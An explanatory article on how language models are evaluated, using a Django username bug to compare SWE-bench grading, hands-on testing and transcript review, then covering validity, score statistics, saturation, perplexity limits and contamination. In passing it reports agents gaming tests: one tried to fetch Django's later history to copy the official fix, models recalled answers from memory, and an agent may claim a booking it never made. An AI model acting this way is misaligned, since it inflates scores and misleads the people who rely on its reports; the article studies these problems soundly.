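# The limits of language-model benchmarks, compared with hands-on testing and transcript review

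## How language models are evaluated

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini now write software, answer research questions and operate other programs. Developers cannot tell from a model's inner workings what it will be able to do, so they find out by trying it, as users do.

Much of the public evidence about language models comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that let anyone compare models on the same tasks. In *hands-on testing*, a person uses the model on work of their own choice and judges the results without a scoring rule set in advance. People in the field often call this a vibe check. *Transcript review* means systematically reading the record a model leaves as it works, to learn how a result came about. A small bug in Django,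 a popular Python framework for building websites, shows how these methods can give quite different pictures of the same piece of work.

### One bug, from report to score

Django checks new usernames against a pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`, meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The `$` matches the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a report on Django's public bug tracker, Grosse pointed out that names ending in a line break therefore get through, and suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The only change in Django's fix was to replace `$` with `\Z` in two places, the check for plain ASCII names and the check for names in other alphabets.

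The bug is now a task, `django__django-11099`, in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original, larger set of tasks from GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. On GitHub, an *issue* is a bug report or feature request, and a *pull request* is a proposed change to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the project had merged (accepted), that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the software and check the result. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and dropped any candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier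 coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers, three to a task, checked 1,699 of these in 2024 for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified.

A model that attempts the newline task gets Grosse's text and all of Django's code from before the fix. The repair is small, but the Django tasks in SWE-bench average about 6,400 files and 407,000 lines of code. The model has to return a patch, which is a file that lists the lines to remove and add. It doesn't see the human fix or the tests used to grade the patch.

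Grading is mechanical. A script puts the repository back into its old state, installs it, adds the tests from the human pull request and applies the model's patch on top. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the script tries to repair its formatting and applies it once more. It then runs the test files that the human pull request had touched and compares the results with two lists. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it; here they must include some check that Django refuses a name ending in a line break, because that is the behaviour the fix alters. The *pass-to-pass* tests, also called regression tests, worked all along and have to go on working, which guards against a cure that breaks something else, such as a pattern so strict that it turns away ordinary names. Write $F_i$ and $P_i$ for the two lists belonging to task $i$, and $N$ for the number of tasks.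 Then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. If the tests cover both checks, a patch that fixed only the ASCII check would score 0, the same as a patch that deleted the file. The benchmark records the model's work on the newline bug only as a pass or a fail, and a pass adds 0.2 percentage points to a score out of 500 tasks.

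A *grader* is whatever decides whether an attempt counts as a success. In SWE-bench the grader is a set of tests, and in a quiz it may be a program that compares the answer with a key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contrasts such code with human experts and *LLM judges*. Anthropic treats human experts as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a second language model that marks the work against written criteria. It can mark things that nobody knows how to write a test for, like the tone of a reply to an angry customer or the readability of a function. However, its marks can differ from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises teams to check them against human experts.

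### The same patch in other hands

A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, reads the patch itself. Django's bug tracker records part of this review for the human fix. An early version also changed the start of the pattern from `^` to `\A`. A reviewer remarked that the tests did not cover a line break at the beginning of a name. The contributor found that the two symbols behave identically in this setting and put the `^` back. No test of Django's behaviour could have distinguished the two versions, but the review made the change smaller and led someone to check the start of the pattern.

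Suppose a model instead leaves the pattern alone and adds several lines to each check to reject any name ending in a line break. The tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably ask why the patch needs those lines when two characters would do. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, showed real maintainers patches that passed the tests and asked for their main reason whenever they wanted changes. They could choose from three reasons: the patch did not really solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for instance wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The right tests can in principle catch the first two problems, but tests mostly miss poor code quality. Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, warned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable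 work and that model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code.

A developer who works with the model for a month will see few tasks like the newline bug. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of the benchmark comes from Django. The engineers who screened the benchmark judged that someone familiar with the code could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. The developer's own code is likely to be private and her requests vague, and a good share of the work will be designing new features. She can also send a patch back with comments. A model on the benchmark can't revise its patch in response to comments, which METR lists among the reasons not to compare its results directly with those of human programmers. After a month, she has a view on whether the model takes correction, how much of her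 day goes into checking its output, and whether forty of its changes still make sense together.

Developers take this kind of evidence seriously. Anthropic first developed its coding tool Claude Code using feedback from employees and outside users, and added formal evaluations later. But nobody can repeat a month of use under the same conditions. Anthropic says this usually becomes a problem when users report that a product "feels worse" after an update and the team has no way to check except to guess and try again.

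Neither the score nor the finished patch shows how the model reached its solution. In 2023 that process was short. The first models to attempt SWE-bench received a selection of files in a single prompt and replied with a patch, and the best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Models now mostly attempt it as *agents*. An agent is a language model that works in steps, opening a file or running a command and then using the output to choose the next step. The *scaffold* consists of the prompts, the tools and the program that keeps this loop running. One well-known scaffold, SWE-agent, gives the model a file viewer that displays a hundred lines at a time, an editing tool that checks for errors, and a search command. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

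The *transcript* is the full record of such a run: the instructions, any reasoning the model writes out, each tool call and its result, and the final answer. For the newline bug, it would show whether the agent reproduced the fault and ran the existing tests, or just pasted in the pattern Grosse had suggested. A transcript can also show an agent looking for the official fix. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from Poolside, a company that develops coding models, includes a step from another Django task in which the agent tried to download Django's public repository and search its later history for commits that mention the feature. The command failed, but if it had worked, the agent could have copied the official fix and received the same score of 1 as an agent that understood the bug. OpenAI found something similar in the written reasoning of GPT-5.2, which recalled that a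 certain parameter was added to Django around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that parameter, although it was not explicitly requested in the task description.

An agent's transcript can differ from the actual outcome. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account may miss a failure that a simple automatic check would catch.

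### From a score to a decision

METR asks whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the issues in real open-source projects. Most readers of benchmark scores answer some version of this question without noticing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) spells out the inferences involved. Readers infer an ability from the score, and from that ability they infer that the model is useful in real work and that it is safe to deploy. Either of these last two inferences can fail while the other holds.

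Inferring ability from a score depends on *internal validity*, meaning whether the score reflects what the model can do on the tasks in the test. A score of 1 on the newline task should mean that the model can find and fix this kind of fault, but it might mean that the model memorized the answer. OpenAI reported that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identifier, wrote out the correct fix, including the line numbers. A score of 0 can also mislead if the scaffold offers a tool that the model cannot operate or the tests require a detail that the issue never mentions. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of both kinds of problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the company's recommendation of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, after an audit of that benchmark.

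*External validity* concerns the step from ability to usefulness, or whether an ability that a model really has, and showed in a test, carries over to the places where people want to use it. A model may be excellent at small repairs in Django and much weaker in a company's private code, whose conventions it has never seen. Whether a problem concerns internal or external validity depends on what the evaluator is claiming. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that runs out of its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write, before it finishes a cyberattack exercise. If the evaluator wanted to know what the model can do at all, the cut-off makes the measurement unreliable, which is a problem of internal validity. If the aim was to measure this model with this scaffold and budget, the measurement is sound, but it may not apply to an attacker with more money, which is a problem of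 external validity.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues criticize multiple-choice quizzes on this ground because people rarely use a language model by giving it four options. Brand and Denain argue that SWE-bench Verified, usually described as a test of something like "software engineering", should be described more narrowly as a test of fixing small, well-described problems in familiar Python projects. They think a near-perfect score would be strong evidence of that narrower ability. The broad label would still be wrong even if the grading were flawless and the model had not memorized any answers.

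Improving one kind of validity can reduce another. Screening out vague issues made the grading fairer, because a model no longer failed for guessing wrong about what someone wanted. But Brand and Denain point out that it also removed the vagueness engineers deal with every day. Some critics also object to issues that contain their own solution, as Grosse's does, calling this a leak that makes the benchmark too easy. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often suggest a fix, so a benchmark without such reports would be less realistic. Both sides seem right, but about different claims. Because the issue suggests a fix, the newline task is weak evidence that a model can diagnose a fault, though it is still good evidence that the model can handle an ordinary bug report.

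Pass/fail scores are often a poor measure of whether an agent is safe to deploy. As Kirgis and colleagues observe, a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same 0 as one that deletes an entire branch of the repository, though the second is clearly less safe. An agent that passes can also have done damage or ignored a rule on the way to a correct result.

### Who relies on which evidence

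Companies that develop models use benchmarks most visibly at launch. OpenAI reports results on a range of benchmarks with every release. It also uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling models with dangerous abilities. A faulty benchmark task can therefore distort both advertising and safety decisions.

Businesses that build on these models ask a narrower question, whether a new model will do their work better than the old one. A public score helps only as far as the benchmark resembles their work. Many try the model by hand. Anthropic, which has an interest in customers moving quickly to new models, recommends writing a small private benchmark, starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. It says that teams with such tests can switch in days, while others face weeks of checking.

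Safety evaluators have the strongest reason to read transcripts. When they want to know whether a coding agent might delete a database, its average score is nearly irrelevant, and a handful of confirmed incidents may be enough to show that it could. The examples that Kirgis and colleagues collected come largely from organisations that do safety evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

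Forecasters tend to favour benchmarks because they want to track a trend over several years, which requires a measure that stays comparable over that time. Kapoor and colleagues note that policy analysts, industry leaders and groups that study AI risk have all cited METR's time-horizon graph as evidence that abilities are rising fast. The graph plots the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans. METR itself advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence and not as decisive.

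## What a benchmark score measures

In the months before OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, the top published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Reading this as progress in software engineering assumes that the rise wasn't just luck and that the tasks test software engineering. A short calculation mostly settles whether the rise was just luck.

### The margin of error

Suppose the 500 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, and let $p$ be the share of the pool that the model would solve. Each result $r_i$ is then 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p$ and, because $r_i^2 = r_i$, its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of $n$ independent results add up to $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get an average divides the variance by $n^2$, which gives

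$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{np(1-p)}{n^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and $p$. On 500 tasks, it is 1.8 percentage points for a score of 80.9% and 1.9 points for a score of 74.9%. For the difference between two independent runs, the squares of the standard errors add, so the standard error of the rise is about 2.6 points. The six-point rise is 2.3 times that, so the improvement is probably real, but the 95% interval for its size is about 1 to 11 points.

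Independence is too pessimistic an assumption here, since both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that defeats one model often defeats the other. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the newer model solved and $c$ the share that only the older one solved. The rise is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Tasks on which the models agree add nothing to $b + c$. With independent runs, the two models would disagree on about 35% of the tasks. If instead the newer model solved 45 tasks the older one missed, and missed 15 the older one solved, they would disagree on only 12%. The standard error would fall to 1.5 points, making the same six-point rise nearly four standard errors. Readers can't do this calculation from the two overall scores, which is a good reason for developers to publish results task by task.

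Running the benchmark several times helps less than one might think. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of success on task $i$, which may be anything from 0 to 1. With $K$ runs of every task,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{K}\right]$$

Running the benchmark more times shrinks only the second term, the random variation between attempts at the same task. The uncertainty from which tasks ended up in the benchmark remains. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also not independent draws, because nearly half come from Django, so the simple formula probably understates the uncertainty about Python projects in general.

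Public rankings often rest on gaps much smaller than six points. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 94.6% of them correctly and led the next two models by less than half a point. That lead is smaller than the value of one question, which is just over half a point.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

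An average also hides how a model's failures are spread. Two measures bring this out. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If attempts are independent, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in reliability. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 99.999%, but its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If another agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its average score, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 90%. Users can learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but they have to check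 everything the first one does.

The right measure depends on how the work is checked. If a program can verify an answer, as a proof checker can, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough, and pass@k is the relevant measure. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had survived an earlier check for errors. For task $t$, let $\hat{p}_t$ be the share of the five runs that succeeded. Their measure of consistent outcomes over $T$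 tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

The consistency score equals 1 when each task has the same outcome in every run and approaches 0 when outcomes resemble coin flips. A task solved in four runs out of five contributes 0.36. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

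Over two years of releases, reliability improved much more slowly than average accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Their stated confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

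An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score of 1 on that task, so a weak model can look very consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Consistent failure may also explain part of this result. The samples are small too. On 26 tasks, a single-run score of 80% has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy seems fairly secure for these two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

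### Whether the tasks match the name

A benchmark score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks support the claims their makers make about them. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. A language model cut the set to 522, and human readers then selected 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

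Twenty-nine experts then coded each article on 21 items. The items follow a chain from *phenomenon* to *task* to *metric* to the *claims* drawn from the results. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final number matches the answer key.

The articles had weaknesses at every step. About 22% never defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some of them from it. Exact matching with an answer key was the only metric in 40.7%. Just 16.0% gave any uncertainty estimate or statistical test, so most left out even the calculation above, and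 only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it should.

These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, and agreement between the two reviewers was moderate at best, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, including some of the most widely quoted.

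Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, and measure any parts of it separately. They should keep other skills out of the score, for instance by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. Tasks should represent the whole range of the ability. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use convenient numbers, so they don't predict how a model handles awkward ones. Makers who reuse old data should state its weaknesses, and all makers should plan for leaked answers. They should also report uncertainty, study models' errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. Applied to GSM8K, these recommendations suggest that it is a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions but a doubtful test of "logical reasoning". Brand and Denain reach a similar conclusion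 about SWE-bench Verified.

### Separating size, ability and error

The review relied on judgement, while a statistical approach looks at patterns across many scores. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is *discriminant validity*. Without discriminant validity, there is no reason to say the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

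Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from a method that psychologists use on intelligence tests. A factor model explains a table of scores $B$, with one row per test and one column per test-taker, through a few hidden abilities:

$$B = LF + E$$

$F$ holds each test-taker's abilities, $L$ holds how much each test draws on each ability, and $E$ is error, such as the effect of a confusingly worded question. Language models pose a problem that human test-takers don't, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it. If a factor model doesn't account for size, the general ability it estimates may just be size. Computer scientists have methods that predict scores from size, but the version Kearns compares against leaves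 out the error term, so its estimates of ability include each benchmark's quirks.

Kearns combines the two approaches:

$$B' = L\,[\,w \log n\,] + E$$

Here $n$ is a model's number of parameters and $w$ is how strongly each ability grows with $n$. Size affects ability, ability affects scores, and $E$ is the part of the scores that neither explains. $B'$ is the table of scores after two corrections. The first corrects for guessing, which alone would score about 50% on a two-option test. The second corrects for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow, rising slowly near the bottom and top and quickly in between.

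The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. In the combined model, this factor split into three, of 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest is weighted towards counting and simple parsing, the second towards judgements such as spotting sarcasm, and the smallest towards keeping track of many steps.

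Kearns concludes that the single factor was a stand-in for size, but the thesis's own results leave this uncertain. A version that corrected for the S-curve but left size out gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the correction seems to account for most of the effect that Kearns attributes to size.

The evidence on prediction is also thin. Kearns held back each subtask in turn, fitted the models to the lower 80% of its scores and predicted the rest. The combined model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for the rival method and 3.561 for size alone. It beat the rival on 12 of 19 subtasks, but about 70% of its average advantage comes from one subtask, and the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). The thesis is more useful for explaining what would have to be separated than for showing that anyone has done so.

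### How far benchmarks agree

Benchmarks are useful because a team can run one overnight for the price of the computing, run it again the next year, and compare models that no single person has used side by side. Individual benchmarks have faults, but their results agree surprisingly well with one another.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same general pattern with 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

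Such agreement helps show which of two models is stronger overall, because faults peculiar to one benchmark tend to cancel out across many. But it can count against discriminant validity. If a maths score agrees with a coding score nearly as well as with another maths score, the maths score is mostly evidence of general strength and only slight evidence of ability in maths specifically.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks is also an artefact of which models are sampled. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmark scores agree more closely across a sample that spans a long period than they would among this year's models, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

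Benchmark scores have some structure beyond the single factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and, apparently, maths. Other researchers have found one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to small, unrepresentative sets of benchmarks. Safety is more clearly separate from capability. Across 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports strong correlations within groups of similar tests but weak or negative correlations between capability and safety tests. A high general score is therefore no reason to expect safe behaviour.

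Epoch AI uses the common ranking to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows comparisons over longer periods than any single benchmark lasts. Such an index depends on the choices made in building it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a shared scale to average scores because results on single questions are often unavailable. One example in the paper is that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, even if every answer stayed the same.

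### Benchmarks and human ratings

Agreement among benchmarks would mean little if none of them matched people's judgments. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether benchmark scores match human ratings, using four sizes of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. They hired 2,104 people to compare its replies with those of GPT-3.5 in more than 13,000 dialogues, with at least three people judging each comparison on a seven-point scale. They then compared the average ratings with the four models' scores on 160 automatic benchmarks.

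Benchmark scores and human ratings rose together in every broad area, from factual questions to writing, but not in some narrower categories. Ratings for safety, and for resisting attempts to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language help and open question answering had no clear relation to most benchmarks. The researchers fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth, mostly with good results.

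With only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 before it is significant at the usual 5% level. These four also belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so anything that improves with size will correlate with anything else that does. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, but scores from four models can never yield more than three. They warn against reading too much into the predictions. The study supports the claim that, within one family, the larger model that does better on benchmarks is usually also the one people prefer. The main evidence on whether this holds between rival models of similar strength comes from user-vote rankings, which have their own biases.

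### How benchmarks wear out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the newer model had tools and the 2025 models did not, but most of the room for improvement on the exam disappeared in under two years.

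A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

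The S-shaped curve shows why the last stretch is so uninformative. If $s$ is the score and $a$ the underlying ability, then on a logistic curve

$$\frac{ds}{da} \propto s(1-s)$$

At a score of 50%, $s(1-s)$ is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, so the same gain in ability moves the score only a fifth as far. The standard error also shrinks, but only with the square root of $s(1-s)$, so detecting the same difference in ability takes about five times as many questions at 95% as at 50%. GPQA Diamond is already in this range. Mentat lists all the leading models between 91% and 95%, a spread of about eight questions. SWE-bench Verified is close to this range, with Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. Percentage points are also not equal steps in ability, since gaining six points near the top can take a much larger increase in ability than gaining six in the middle.

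New questions can start the cycle again, but the old kind of question may be running out. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual tasks as text only, easy to grade, and short enough for experts to finish within several hours, with experts outperforming models. By May 2026, such benchmarks had little left to measure, and Epoch AI recommended dropping at least one of these requirements.

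The easiest way to make a benchmark harder was to add images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which seems to take a person well under half an hour. Longer tasks are another option, such as playing a run of card games in which a model has to improve as it plays, or writing a compiler as good as the ones programmers commonly use. But length alone doesn't guarantee that a test will be hard. On one test of keeping track of large amounts of text, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had stayed below 40%.

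Benchmark makers can also include tasks whose answers are hard to grade and rely on institutions that already grade such work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and journals or writing contests could do something similar. Finally, benchmark makers can set tasks beyond any expert's ability. Epoch AI collects unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and optimisation tasks, such as making code faster, have no natural maximum. Each of these options takes more time or money than the old method, and benchmarks become less repeatable as grading becomes less mechanical.

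### Perplexity as a single yardstick

One way round saturation is to do without questions. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*, and one can measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. If $q_j$ is the probability that the model gave to the $j$-th piece of text that actually came next, then over $M$ pieces

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln q_j \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

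A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Measuring perplexity doesn't require an answer key. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also released OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) write that these figures cover 13 models tested on unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. They report that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

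Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports from Kaplan's figures that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Kaplan takes a low loss to indicate a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

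Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it is, which would help a company stay under a limit. Pachocki had already conceded that the measure ignores progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and had proposed limits that combine perplexity with other measurements.

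Kaplan's argument against perplexity relies on an index built from benchmarks to show that GPT-4o and o3 differ. According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative would keep such an index. Labs would also test whether their models can evade safety monitoring and track how much AI is speeding up AI research.

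## Contamination: when models have seen the answers

An index built from benchmarks can be no better than the scores that go into it. A score may be too high because the model's training data included the questions or because the model looked up the answers during the test. Both are forms of *contamination*. Some contamination amounts to cheating, and some is hard to tell apart from learning. Its effect on a score ranges from nothing to ten points or more.

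### Four routes

The newline bug in Django illustrates all four routes. Django's public history contains Grosse's report and the official fix, so a model trained on GitHub code may have seen the exact question and its answer. It may also have seen a tutorial explaining why `$` allows a final line break in Python, which gives the same fix in other words. It may have been trained on thousands of other small repairs graded the same way. An agent with internet access can also find the fix during the test, as Poolside's agent tried to do.

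Training on exact copies of test questions makes a benchmark score equally unreliable whether or not the developer does it knowingly. Doing it knowingly is cheating, but it often seems to be an accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores, word for word in that data. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

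Reading a tutorial is ordinary learning, but practising on lookalike tasks is harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and they point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. A model may therefore practise on tasks that closely resemble a test without ever seeing the test, and no general rule forbids this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company trained that model on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of spotting patterns in coloured grids, and the ARC Prize Foundation then tested it on private ones.

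Such practice becomes overfitting when the model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call *shallow generalization*. This seems a workable dividing line, since a model that had become better at logic in general should improve on both.

Whether finding an answer online is cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A doctor who asks a research agent a clinical question may not care that the right answer came from an exam-preparation site, but an evaluator measuring clinical reasoning learns very little from that answer. Looking up the answer key isn't part of the task, even when the model is supposed to search the web.

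### How evaluators look for it

Developers mostly search their training data for copied text. The filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that also occur in a test question, and the one for GPT-4 looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after such cleaning, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data (training text written by another model). Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on reworded test questions they had found in Olmo 3's data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

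A *canary string* is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can exclude every document that contains it from training, and a model that can complete the code has probably trained on those files. This only works if developers filter for the code and people who copy the questions copy the code too. Someone discussing one question on a forum is unlikely to include it. OpenAI recommends using canary strings strictly and password-protecting datasets posted online.

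Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they can test what a model recalls. If a model reproduces the exact wording of a comment in a program, that program was almost certainly in its training data. A failure to recall the wording is much weaker evidence that the program was absent, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Another method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reports that GPT models did much better on coding problems from before this cutoff. The method assumes that the newer problems are equally hard and that the cutoff date is known precisely. It can also rule out memorization as the reason for a high score. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for example, took place after the training data for Claude Mythos Preview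 ended. Anthropic's system card for that model reports a score of 97.6%, against 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the test has only six problems.

Evaluators can also write a parallel test, with new questions in the style of the old ones. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8k, the grade-school maths benchmark, and called the new set GSM1k. NLP News reports that models in the Phi and Mistral families scored about 10% lower on the new questions, a sign that they had overfitted to the old ones.

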